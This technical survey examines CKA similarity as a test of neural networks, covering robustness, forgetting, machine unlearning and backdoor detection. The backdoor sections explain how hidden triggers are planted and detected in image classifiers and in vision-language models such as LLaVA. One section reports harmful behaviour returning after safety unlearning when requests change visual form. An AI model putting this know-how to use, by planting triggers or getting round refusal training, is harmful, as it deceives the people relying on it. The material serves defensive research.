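Liu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by value, an estimate of how much each image helps a simple classifier that labels new images by their nearest neighbours. They trained some ResNet-18 networks on the 1,180 most valuable images and others on the 5,000 least valuable. They chose these sizes to equalise accuracy, which averaged 47.97% for the high-value networks and 48.07% for the low-value ones over three seeds. Both kinds fitted almost all of their training images.

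The researchers then ran a 40-step adversarial attack, which makes small changes to an image's pixels to cause a wrong answer. No pixel could change by more than about 3% of its range. They checked the network's answer at each step. On average, the low-value networks were correct at 3.85 of the 40 steps and the high-value ones at 1.33. Both averages are low partly because the networks misclassified more than half of the images before any attack.

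The high-value networks are clearly less resistant to small changes in the image, and their accuracy did not reveal this. The same difference appeared on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes (averages of 20.89 and 10.46), and on a dataset of faces (2.34 and 1.30).

The privacy results varied more. Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify a network's training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. Random guessing would identify 0.1% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the attack based on the network's confidence identified 0.16% for the high-value networks and 0.12% for the low-value ones, so neither leaked much. On the faces, an attack based on the spread of the predicted probabilities identified 1.43% for the high-value networks and 0.32% for the low-value ones.

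The CKA heat maps cover the first convolution and the eight residual blocks. In the high-value networks, the late layers resembled one another more. The last hidden layer of these networks had a lower participation ratio (10.8 compared with 28.5), so fewer directions carried most of the variance.

Liu and colleagues suggest that high-value images tend to be easy, typical examples of their class. Once the early layers have separated such images, classifying them requires little further rearrangement in the later layers. A network trained on harder images must also represent the variation within each class, which takes more directions and more processing.

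### Testing the explanation

The heat maps fit this account, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the maps could predict which networks were weaker. They already knew which ones were, and they compared the maps by eye without quantifying late-layer similarity. The low participation ratio is not fully independent evidence, because layers that concentrate their variance in the same few directions tend to have high CKA.

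Other networks in the same study show how poorly the participation ratio tracks resistance to the attack. All of these are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Images | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 40 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value images | 5,000 | 48.07% | 3.85 | 28.5 |
| High-value images | 1,180 | 47.97% | 1.33 | 10.8 |
| From scratch | 4,000 | 67.71% | 3.58 | 14.3 |
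| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 1,850 | 67.88% | 1.00 | 25.1 |
| High-value images | 20,000 | 88.54% | 10.03 | 9.6 |
| High-value images | 40,000 | 93.38% | 17.60 | 9.8 |
| All images | 49,000 | 94.84% | 18.60 | 10.5 |

The pre-trained networks had learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, before the researchers fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. They were more vulnerable than networks of equal accuracy trained from scratch, but their participation ratio was higher. The same was true on TinyImageNet and the faces. The more vulnerable network therefore had the lower ratio in the data-selection pairs but the higher ratio in the pre-training pairs. Liu and colleagues published CKA maps only for the data-selection pairs, so it is not known whether late-layer similarity would distinguish the pre-trained networks from those trained from scratch.

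The high-value rows are also hard to reconcile with a simple link between participation ratio and resistance. As the training set grew from 1,180 to 40,000 images, the average number of correct answers rose from 1.33 to 17.60, while the participation ratio stayed close to 10. Accuracy rose too, so this is not a matched comparison, but it shows that resistance can increase greatly while the ratio stays low. Training set size is also a possible cause of the original difference, because the low-value networks had four times as many training images. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of their value.

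The participation ratio fits another weakness, model stealing, somewhat better. In this attack, someone trains a copy of a network from its outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that a representation with fewer important directions is easier to copy, and the high-value networks were easier to copy than the low-value ones. The pre-trained CIFAR-10 networks, which had a higher ratio, were harder to copy when the copies started from random weights. Those copies reached 58.05% accuracy, compared with 62.60% for copies of the networks trained from scratch. This protection disappeared when the attacker started from the same public pre-trained weights.

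A further experiment casts some doubt on the idea that some layers in the high-value networks contributed little. Removing the smallest half of the weights in every layer lowered these networks' accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, compared with only 3.2 for the low-value networks. The late layers could still have contributed little, because the damage could have come from pruning the early ones. Deleting late residual blocks, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

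Sharpness was the measure that best matched the attack results. It is the amount by which a network's error rises when its weights change slightly in the worst direction, and it was higher for the more vulnerable network in every matched pair. For the CIFAR-10 data-selection pair, however, average sharpness was 0.059 and 0.041, with a standard deviation of about 0.014 for each, so three seeds are not enough to establish that difference.

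To test whether CKA can predict vulnerability, researchers could train many networks to the same accuracy by different methods and rank them by late-layer similarity before running any attack. That ranking would have to match the attack results better than a ranking by sharpness or training-set size.

### Language models after further training

Liu and colleagues also compared three existing language models that solve maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had gone through conventional training, which included worked examples. SimpleRL and PRIME had gone straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, without the worked examples.

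The researchers further trained all three on film reviews, then repeated seven maths tests:

| Model | Average score before | Average score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 56.1 | 55.2 | 0.9 |
| SimpleRL | 53.9 | 47.5 | 6.3 |
| PRIME | 53.7 | 20.8 | 32.9 |

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they keep their existing skills when trained on an unrelated subject. The initial scores were within 2.5 points of one another, so nobody could have predicted PRIME's collapse from them. A pair of larger models, with 32 billion parameters, showed a similar difference. SimpleRL fell from 58.0 to 43.6, while Instruct fell only from about 61.5 to 58.2.

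In the CKA maps of the smaller models, neighbouring layers became very similar earlier in the network in SimpleRL and PRIME than in Instruct. Liu and colleagues interpret this as less distinct processing from layer to layer. But PRIME lost five times as many points as SimpleRL even though both showed the pattern, so the pattern alone does not indicate how much a model will forget.

The difference between the maps could also come from inflated scores, because Liu and colleagues used the standard CKA formula with only 500 prompts for layers of several thousand neurons. Debiased CKA is needed to check this. The models' separate training processes differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot identify which difference caused the forgetting. Liu and colleagues describe the result as an association.

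### Using CKA to find hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network during training. The network handles ordinary inputs normally, but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Held-out accuracy stays normal because the test set does not contain the trigger, and a CKA score computed on the same test set may miss the backdoor too.

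Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, propose a method for customers who pay other companies to train their models. The customer orders the same model from two independent suppliers and looks for an input pattern that makes the two results behave differently:

1. Take about 1,000 clean inputs and search for a small pattern that, when added to them, pushes a model towards a particular output.
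2. During the search, favour patterns that lower the CKA between the two models' activations on the altered inputs.
3. Train each model a little further on 10% of the clean data.
4. Flag a model if this training reduces the pattern's success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

The last two steps are needed because a clean network can also react strongly to small patterns. Further training on clean data usually weakens a planted response, so a large drop in the response suggests that the pattern activated a backdoor.

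In the second step, centring would hide a trigger that added exactly the same amounts to every input's activations. The triggers Wang and colleagues studied evidently did more. In the first group of layers of a ResNet-18, CKA was 0.974 for clean models and 0.945 for backdoored ones, compared with 0.872 and 0.427 in the fourth group, so the researchers used the fourth group for detection.

They tested the method on image classifiers, on CLIP, which matches images with text, and on LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The ranges below cover the different attacks and, for CLIP and LLaVA, two datasets each:

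| Model and data | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 97.5% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| CLIP | 90% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| LLaVA | 90% to 95% | 0% to 10% |

In a separate comparison of model designs, *Lie Detector* reports a 100% detection rate across the designs, but its own results include a rate of 80% for Mini-GPT4, another model that combines images and text.

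CKA was only one part of the detector. Without the further training in steps 3 and 4, the method wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models. Adding those steps reduced the error to zero in the same tests. If 1 supplier in 100 were dishonest, even a 10% error rate would lead to about ten false accusations for every real backdoor. Wang and colleagues report that CKA worked better than canonical correlation and cosine similarity, but this comparison does not show how well the search would work without any similarity score.

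Some detectors that do not compare two suppliers' models did nearly as well on the simpler tasks. MM-BD, for example, detected 92.5% to 95% of the backdoored TinyImageNet classifiers. The gap was larger on LLaVA, where the best alternative detected 80% to 85%.

The method assumes that the suppliers work independently, because two models with the same backdoor might react to its trigger in the same way. It also assumes that the attacker does not know how the customer will check the models, so the results do not show how well the method would withstand someone trying to evade it. The search looks for a pattern that can be added to an image, so it may not work for a trigger such as an unusual kind of object.

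Wang and colleagues justify using CKA with what they call a theorem, which says that models with higher CKA agree more closely on their task. This cannot be true in general, because stretching a hidden layer can lower CKA without changing any output. A low score between two suppliers' models is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that either has a backdoor.

### Detection from outputs alone

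Two related studies suggest that activations are often unnecessary for finding backdoors. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) sent the same stage of training to several cloud providers. All of the providers started from the same weights, so honest ones should return similar models. The researchers kept the accuracy of the backdoored models close to that of the clean ones so that accuracy could not be used to identify them.

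The returned models were compared using five measures, including linear CKA on the final layer and the cosine distance between the models' outputs on clean test data. In the main comparison, with eight honest and eight malicious providers, all five measures separated the clean pairs from the others. Distances between the weights became unreliable under some training settings, but CKA still separated the groups.

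The method's main result, 239 correct decisions out of 240, came from Zest, which compares how models respond when parts of an input are hidden. Jia and colleagues preferred Zest because it takes less computation than CKA and does not require access to activations. They tested Zest, but not CKA, against attackers who knew about the check. Their statistical test needed about six honest providers to work reliably, and it assumed that the malicious ones did not cooperate.

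In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors triggered by natural images from outside the task. For example, a backdoored classifier of ten kinds of object might assign every picture of some unrelated object to the same class. They trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, and the two groups had the same accuracy.

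The researchers measured how far each network's class scores, before conversion to probabilities, were from those of the clean reference networks. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, this comparison misclassified only 2 of the 28 networks. It misclassified none when all the networks had gone through adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make networks more resistant to attack. K-Arm, a detector that searches for small trigger patterns, did much worse on the same networks.

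Accuracy was normal on the test images, which contained no triggers, but the full set of output scores still revealed the backdoors. Accuracy measures only whether the highest score belongs to the correct class, so it discards most of the information in the outputs. Berta and colleagues' comparison is a sensible check to try before CKA if a customer knows the training data and method and has the resources to train reference networks.

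### CKA and robustness

Robustness is a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. One could assess it by using CKA to compare a new network with one already known to be robust. This would work only if robust networks reliably resembled one another. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested whether they do in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They trained or collected networks with several levels of resistance to adversarial attack and computed the similarity between the last hidden layers of networks at the same level.

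On ImageNet1k, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, CKA between networks rose with robustness, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet the relationship was not statistically significant. Three other similarity measures produced broadly similar results, so the inconsistency does not seem to be specific to CKA. A high CKA with a robust network may therefore indicate robustness on some datasets but not on others.

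Similar representations did not guarantee similar predictions. As the networks became more robust, they agreed less often on the class of ordinary images. On ImageNet1k, CKA was higher for images on which two networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreements to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the networks' predictions more alike.

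The results depended on the choice of inputs. The researchers also altered photographs until each produced nearly the same activations in one network as a photograph of a different class. This tends to add only the features that the network uses. On these images, similarity between networks rose with robustness on all three datasets. Robust networks may therefore rely on some of the same features, which ordinary photographs do not isolate.

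CKA can also measure how much fine-tuning has changed a network. *When Adaptation Hurts* (2026) examines fine-tuned versions of MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. On data very different from the fine-tuning data, versions whose later parts stayed more similar to the original tended to perform better. Similarity in the encoder, the part that first processes the image, predicted performance less reliably. This supports checking CKA layer by layer after fine-tuning, but the result is a correlation across fine-tuning methods and datasets, and the models were not matched for accuracy.

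Researchers can also use CKA during training. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) compares several similarity measures in a method for making image classifiers more robust to corrupted images. With CKA, a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images rose from 32.9% to 34.8%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 69.2% to 68.6%. A simpler measure, the ℓ₁ norm, raised accuracy on corrupted images to 36.8% but reduced clean accuracy to 67.4%. Training with CKA can therefore improve robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, but this does not show that measuring CKA in a finished network would predict its robustness.

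Similarity to human vision is also an unreliable guide to a model's weaknesses. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models on 106 benchmarks of brain activity, behaviour and task performance, and found that average scores were at best a weak indicator of accuracy under adversarial attack.

### Reliance on spurious features

A spurious feature, such as the ink marks around skin lesions, helps a network on its training data but has no reliable connection with the correct answer. If one lesion classifier relies on the ink and another does not, their representations may differ and their CKA score may be low, even though both are accurate on photographs with the usual marks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed CKA for finding such differences, but that it does not identify which part of the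 image is responsible.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, designed a controlled test of whether similarity measures can detect this kind of reliance. They added an artificial feature to the training data that indicated the label, and varied how often the feature was correct. Networks trained at the same level of reliability form a group, with five seeds per group. A good measure should give higher scores to pairs within a group than to pairs from different groups. The benchmark applies this test to CKA and 23 other measures, using images, text and graphs.

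This design creates a known difference between networks on which to test CKA, but it does not keep their accuracy equal. The test inputs carry random versions of the artificial feature, so a network that relies on it will make more mistakes, and its lower accuracy can also expose the problem. To measure what CKA adds, researchers would also need to compute it on inputs where the feature still gives the right answer and all the networks score equally well.

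## Checking whether unlearned data has left the representation

Machine unlearning changes a trained network to remove the influence of some of its training data. A company may need it when someone asks for their data to be deleted under privacy law, or when some examples turn out to be wrong. Researchers call the data to remove the forget set and the rest the retain set. Training a new network on only the retain set removes the influence completely, so researchers use this retrained model as the reference. But retraining is slow. In Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, retraining an image classifier took about 78 hours, while one approximate method adjusted the existing network in 30 minutes.

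### How a network can pass without forgetting

Researchers usually judge approximate methods by three tests of the model's outputs. Accuracy on the forget set should fall to the retrained model's level, which is zero if a whole class was removed. Accuracy on the retain set should stay high. A membership inference attack, which guesses from the outputs whether an image was in the training data, should not classify the forget images as training data.

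A trivial change passes the first two tests. The final layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and subtracting a huge constant from the "aeroplane" score stops the network from ever predicting that class. Accuracy on aeroplanes drops to zero, and accuracy on the other classes does not fall. But every hidden layer is unchanged, so its CKA with the original is exactly 1, and anyone with access to the weights can add the constant back.

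Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that matching the retrained model's outputs perfectly does not guarantee that the unlearned data has left the representation. They take a retrained model whose final layer ignores some direction in activation space, and shift the activations of every forget image by the same amount along that direction. The outputs do not change, but if the shift is large enough, a linear classifier can separate the forget images' activations from all the others.

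CKA would miss this shift if computed on the forget set alone. Centring removes any shift that all the inputs share, so the score would be exactly 1. Detecting the shift requires computing CKA on a mixture of forget and retain images.

### Setting up the comparison

The full comparison needs several retrained models as well as the original and the unlearned one:

1. Train several models on the retain set, changing only the seed.
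2. Run the forget images through every model and record the same late layer. Do the same with the retain images, and keep the two sets of results separate.
3. Compute CKA between the unlearned model and each retrained model, and average the scores.
4. Compute CKA between every pair of retrained models. Their range is the target.
5. Compute CKA between the original and the retrained models. A method that did nothing would get this score.
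6. Compute CKA between the unlearned model and the original to see how much the method changed.

The target CKA is below 1 because two retrained models differ from each other. Yong and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out (aeroplanes in their illustrations). In the last hidden layer, the reference range for pairs of these networks was 0.78 to 0.84 on the forget images and 0.91 to 0.94 on the retain images.

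The original model's average CKA with the retrained ones was 0.580 on the forget images, so successful unlearning should raise it to about 0.80. On the retain images it was already 0.916, which is within the range for retrained pairs. A high score on the retain images suggests that the method has done little damage, but it doesn't measure forgetting.

The choice of layer matters just as much. In each of the three earlier stages that Yong and colleagues examined, the original model, before any unlearning, scored about 0.9 against a retrained model. Almost any unlearning method that leaves the network working would look successful in those stages, and averaging over all the layers would hide most of a difference in the last one.

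Small forget sets can also inflate the standard CKA score. One CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, while the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so debiased CKA is safer in that case.

### Forgetting one class of CIFAR-10

Yong and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods to the original network. In the table, the CKA columns give the average score against the retrained models. The last column shows how accurately a linear probe, trained with the original labels for all ten classes, classifies the forget images.

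| Model | Accuracy, forget | Accuracy, retain | CKA, forget | CKA, retain | Probe, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% |
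| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 0.443 | 0.750 | 49.4% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2% |

Accuracy alone reveals the problem with Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, which damaged the network's performance on the other nine classes. The other five methods passed both accuracy tests, but SSD and the two versions of POUR closed less than a quarter of the gap between the original and the retrained models on the forget images. SCRUB and Amnesiac ended up further from the retrained models than the original was.

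To check whether these gaps exceeded the normal variation between seeds, Yong and colleagues resampled the ten retrained models 10,000 times and recorded how often each network fell outside the resulting range. On the forget images, another retrained model, not among the ten, fell outside 0.09% of the time, while all seven unlearned networks fell outside every time. They interpret a score outside the range as showing a difference from retraining, but a score inside it would not prove that the network had forgotten.

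Membership inference scores should also be compared with the retrained model's. The attack's score on the forget images was 81.1% for the original model and 26.3% for the retrained model, but 4.2% for Amnesiac and 4.9% for SSD. Under the usual rule that lower is better, Amnesiac and SSD would rank above the retrained model, which was never trained on those images.

### Where other measures disagree

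The probe results partly contradict the CKA results. A probe can still recognise 45.1% of the forget images from the retrained model's features, because features learned from the other nine classes are useful for the tenth. SCRUB almost matches that figure, although its CKA is below the original model's. POUR-P has nearly the highest CKA of the seven methods, but the probe recognises 83.4% of the forget images from its features.

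A likely reason is that the two measures capture different properties. The forget set contains only one class, so CKA on that set compares how two networks arrange images within the class, while the probe tests whether the class can be separated from the other nine. Either property can change without the other. Computing CKA on forget and retain images together would make the score also depend on where the class lies relative to the others.

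Yong and colleagues also measured how far, and in which direction, the mean activation of each image set moved between the original network and a later one. Centring removes this shift. For the forget images, SCRUB's shift pointed in almost the same direction as retraining's, with a cosine similarity of 0.925. For the retain images the cosine was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for the extra retrained model, and SCRUB had moved them, on average, about 4.6 times as far as retraining did. SCRUB therefore mainly changed the representation of data it was supposed to leave alone, even though accuracy on those data was 99.0%.

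Comparing directions like this makes sense only if the neurons of different networks correspond. That is plausible here because training started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, but it would not hold for networks initialized with unrelated random weights.

SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that first discards low-variance components, gave a similar pattern across layers. But in the last two stages it gave the extra retrained model lower scores than CKA did, which made the unlearned networks look closer to the reference.

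Relearning is a more practical test. The researchers took networks that no longer predicted the class, trained them further on just five forget images, and counted the epochs until accuracy on unseen images of the class reached 90%.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
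| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D recovered the class sooner than the retrained models and lost less accuracy on the other classes. This is the best evidence in the study that the output tests had missed something important. SCRUB's quick recovery is less informative, since a network that gets every other class wrong may be classifying nearly every image as an aeroplane.

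Amnesiac is hard to judge by CKA. Of the five methods that passed the accuracy tests, it had by far the lowest similarity to the retrained models, yet it never relearned the class within the time allowed. A low score can mean that the method scrambled the forget images' features. Scrambling makes the model differ from a retrained one, but it may also make the class harder to recover.

Yong and colleagues found broadly the same mismatch on larger datasets and with other architectures, though they compared each of those networks with only one retrained model. SCRUB did not always pass the output tests in these experiments. After SCRUB was applied, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 still classified 67.8% of the forget images correctly.

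### Forgetting a hundred classes of ImageNet

Kim and colleagues tested unlearning on a larger scale by removing 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They computed CKA on three other image collections, including Office-Home, which shows everyday objects, and CUB, which covers 200 bird species. They also measured how well the features transfer to these collections by labelling each image according to its five nearest neighbours in feature space.

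| Model | Test accuracy, forgotten classes | Test accuracy, retained classes | CKA with retrained, Office-Home | CKA with retrained, CUB | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | 0.898 | 0.821 | 43.4% |
| Retrained | 0% | 75.6% | 1 | 1 | 36.9% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 76.9% | 0.916 | 0.847 | 43.3% |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.5% | 0.907 | 0.832 | 39.0% |
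| Contrastive unlearning | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.856 | 0.759 | 33.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.083 | 0.098 | 10.4% |

Pseudo-labelling trains the network to give each forget image the most likely label among the remaining classes. DUCK moves the features of each forget image towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. With both methods, accuracy came close to that of the retrained model, and a membership inference attack classified 99% of the forget images as unseen.

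Their features had hardly changed. Pseudo-labelling raised CKA with the retrained model by less than 0.03 on each collection, and its nearest-neighbour accuracy on birds was almost identical to the original model's. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to get the forget images wrong, instead destroyed features that the other classes needed. It still scored 98% on the membership attack.

Kim and colleagues examined what the more successful methods had changed by comparing each fully unlearned network with one in which the same method could alter only the final layer. The two versions had very similar features and similar output scores, so most of the apparent forgetting had occurred in the classifier, much as it does with the subtracted constant.

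None of the methods produced a network more similar to the retrained model than to the original. This is weaker evidence of failure than Kim and colleagues suggest, because an unlearned network starts from the original's weights, while the retrained one starts from a new random point. Some extra similarity to the original is therefore likely regardless of what the network has forgotten. The table's ideal CKA of 1 is the retrained model's score with itself. Comparing that model with a second one retrained from a different seed would show how much of the unlearned networks' shortfall comes from the seed.

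Removing random classes is also a weak test, because the network can learn similar features from the 900 remaining classes. Kim and colleagues therefore removed the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to the pictures in CUB. Retraining without these classes lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy on birds from 43.4% to 23.9%. Pseudo-labelling lowered it only to 37.3%, even though the network correctly classified just 0.6% of test images from the forgotten classes. Its accuracy on the retained classes was within about a point of the retrained model's. The 13.4-point gap between the two models in nearest-neighbour accuracy is much harder to attribute to a change of seed, and it does not depend on CKA.

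### Distance from the original is a poor target

If high similarity to the original model is a sign of failure, an obvious response is to push the features as far from the original's as possible. *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes a method of the same name (EC) that does this at several depths. EC attaches temporary modules to intermediate layers and trains the network to mix the features of forget images with those of retain images, while keeping its accuracy on the retained classes.

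They also removed 100 random ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50, but computed CKA with the original model, using test images from the forgotten classes. Their second measure was the Information Difference Index (IDI), which estimates how much information the late layers carry about the forgotten labels. An IDI of 0 matches the retrained model, and 1 matches the original. The table gives the absolute value of IDI.

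| Model | CKA with original | IDI | Test accuracy, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 76.5% |
| Retrained | 0.862 | 0 | 77.6% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.960 | 0.778 | 75.6% |
| DUCK | 0.902 | 0.538 | 72.3% |
| COLA | 0.893 | 0.867 | 73.8% |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.695 | 0.403 | 75.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.526 | 0.702 | 65.7% |
| EC | 0.387 | 0.051 | 73.8% |
| Random labelling | 0.034 | 0.508 | 9.0% |

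Lee and colleagues count a lower CKA as better, but the retrained model scores 0.862. EC's score of 0.387 means it changed the features far more than retraining without the data would have. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants the information gone, and the IDI of 0.051 suggests that most of it is. But the low CKA is not evidence that the network resembles one that never saw the data.

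The paper's overall score has the same flaw. It is the harmonic mean of nine results, one of which is 100 minus CKA as a percentage. The retrained model is the reference for perfect forgetting, but the formula gives it only about 57, compared with 85.8 for EC. Three other methods also beat the retrained model, including SalUn, which scores 59.6 despite damaging the network so badly that accuracy on the retained classes fell to 35.9%. The score therefore does not measure how close a network is to perfect forgetting.

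CKA and IDI often disagree. Of all the methods, COLA has the CKA with the original model that is closest to the retrained model's CKA with the original, but it also has the worst IDI. Random labelling left features with very little resemblance to the original's, yet its IDI is still 0.508. Two networks can be equally dissimilar to the original but differ from it in unrelated ways, so the comparison also needs CKA with the retrained model.

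A harder version of the experiment, which again removed the classes most similar to CUB, shows this clearly. EC's CKA with the original was 0.779, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.787. But nearest-neighbour accuracy on birds was 45.5% for EC, 43.0% for the original and only 22.8% for the retrained model. EC's features still distinguished birds as well as they had before unlearning. EC's IDI of 0.203 was more favourable, perhaps because IDI measures information about the forgotten ImageNet labels rather than about bird species in general.

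### Forgetting without matching the retrained model

Some evidence also counts against requiring a match with the retrained model at all. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) removed 3,000 individual training images from Transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They scored each unlearning method by how closely its accuracy matched the retrained model's on the forget, retain and test images, multiplying the three scores so that a perfect match gives 1. On one design, Swin-Tiny, the best method scored 0.975, compared with 0.670 for the original model before unlearning.

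Zhao and colleagues then computed CKA layer by layer for two methods and two designs. The early layers barely changed, as in the ResNets. In the later layers, the unlearned network was not necessarily closer to the retrained one than the original was. They conclude that successful unlearning doesn't have to reproduce a retrained model's internal representations.

The conclusion is sound if success means matching outputs, as the study defines it. It doesn't establish whether traces of the removed images remain in the features, because it relies on output scores, which the other studies give reason to doubt. The task also differs because many images similar to the removed ones stayed in the training data, so retrained versions of these Transformers still classified about 70% of the removed images correctly. Removing scattered examples may therefore change the overall representation very little,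 and Kim and colleagues warn that CKA is not sensitive enough to verify the removal of a single example.

The stretched networks described earlier support one of Zhao and colleagues' points, that a mismatch alone does not prove that a network remembers anything. Yong and colleagues partly accept this, and describe agreement with retraining as a diagnostic, not a requirement for every kind of unlearning.

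The right criterion depends on why the data had to be removed. If the aim is to show that a procedure is equivalent to retraining, a CKA outside the range of retrained pairs is direct evidence against equivalence. If the aim is to stop anyone from recovering a class, probes and relearning tests are more relevant, and a network like Amnesiac's may do better on one of them than expected from its CKA. For individual records, a membership test calibrated against retrained models is more relevant than a score averaged over thousands of images.

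In safety work, unlearning often aims instead to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Balaji, Ren and colleagues studied this in models that accept both text and images (*One Modality to Forget Them All*, 2026). Their basic method trains a model to avoid harmful answers and refuse harmful requests, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary inputs close to the original's. After unlearning from text alone, harmful images succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts on LLaVA. Unlearning from images transferred less well, and 13.9% of harmful text requests still succeeded.

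High CKA with the original model would not by itself indicate failure here. A model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, so the features that identify the request should remain. If the training changes only the language part of the model, the image encoder's CKA with the original will be exactly 1, no matter how reliably the model refuses. Retraining such large models from scratch for comparison is too expensive, so CKA can only measure how far the features have moved from the original.

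When Balaji and colleagues changed the visual form of the requests, 58% to 69% of the suppressed harmful behaviour came back across the three designs they tested. They suggest that the training mainly changed when the models refuse and left the underlying knowledge in place. For a developer who needs that knowledge to be gone, the recovery is stronger evidence of failure than any similarity score, and the developer could not have predicted it from the low success rate on the standard images.

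## When the score changes and the network's behaviour does not

The stretched network had the same outputs as the original but a low CKA with it. The stretch changed the activations for every input, but CKA can fall much further when the activations for only some inputs change. Davari, Horoi and colleagues worked out how low the score goes in that case in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). They also chose target CKA heat maps and retrained image classifiers to produce them, with little loss of accuracy.

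### Shifting part of a representation

Take a centred representation X and make a copy of it. In the copy, leave a set S of the inputs where they are, and move all the others a distance c in the same direction v. Let ρ be the share of inputs in S. As c grows, linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²] × √PR.

Here m is the mean activation vector of the unshifted inputs, average ‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activation vectors in X, and PR is the participation ratio of X.

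When c is large, nearly all of the copy's variance lies along v, so its first principal component gives every shifted input one value and every unshifted input another. CKA then approaches uᵀKu / ‖K‖, where u is this two-valued pattern, centred and scaled to length 1, and K is the centred Gram matrix of X. This expression equals the formula above. The arrangement of inputs within each group is identical in X and the copy, but it no longer affects the score.

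Suppose that 10% of the inputs stay in place, the ratio of squared lengths is 0.2 and the participation ratio is 25. The limit is

(0.1 / 0.9) × 0.2 × √25 ≈ 0.11.

A single outlier can have an even larger effect. Because CKA centres each representation, moving one input away from the rest is equivalent to moving all the others in the opposite direction. The formula therefore gives the same result whichever group counts as unshifted, and it is easier to let S be the outlier alone. With 10,000 inputs, ρ is 0.0001. If the outlier's original activation vector had average length, the ratio is 1, and with a participation ratio of 25 the limit is

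(0.0001 / 0.9999) × 1 × √25 ≈ 0.0005.

The other 9,999 inputs are arranged exactly as before.

Davari and colleagues expect the limit to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. But shrinking every activation equally leaves the ratio of squared lengths unchanged. A better reason is that the mean of a large random set of inputs is close to the overall mean, which is zero. If the inputs in S are chosen at random, the expected limit is about √PR / n, where n is the total number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, the expected limit is about 0.0005, whether one input moves or half of them do. A ratio of 0.2 for 1,000 unshifted inputs means those inputs have something in common, such as their class.

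The limit does not give the distance the inputs have to move. If X has no variance along v, the shift starts to dominate the copy when c²ρ(1 − ρ) exceeds the average ‖x‖² divided by √PR. With 10% of the inputs unshifted, this happens when the shift is about 1.5 times the typical length of an activation vector, and CKA has already fallen to about 0.75. The single outlier has to move about 45 times the typical length to lower CKA to 0.71, and about 450 times to lower it to 0.01.

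### Why the next layer can ignore the shift

Each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations, w·x. For a shifted input, this becomes

w·(x + cv) = w·x + c(w·v).

If w is at right angles to v, then w·v is zero and the sum does not change, however large c is. If this is true of every neuron in the next layer, the network's output stays the same. The simplest example is a neuron with no outgoing weight, which can take any value for any input without affecting the output.

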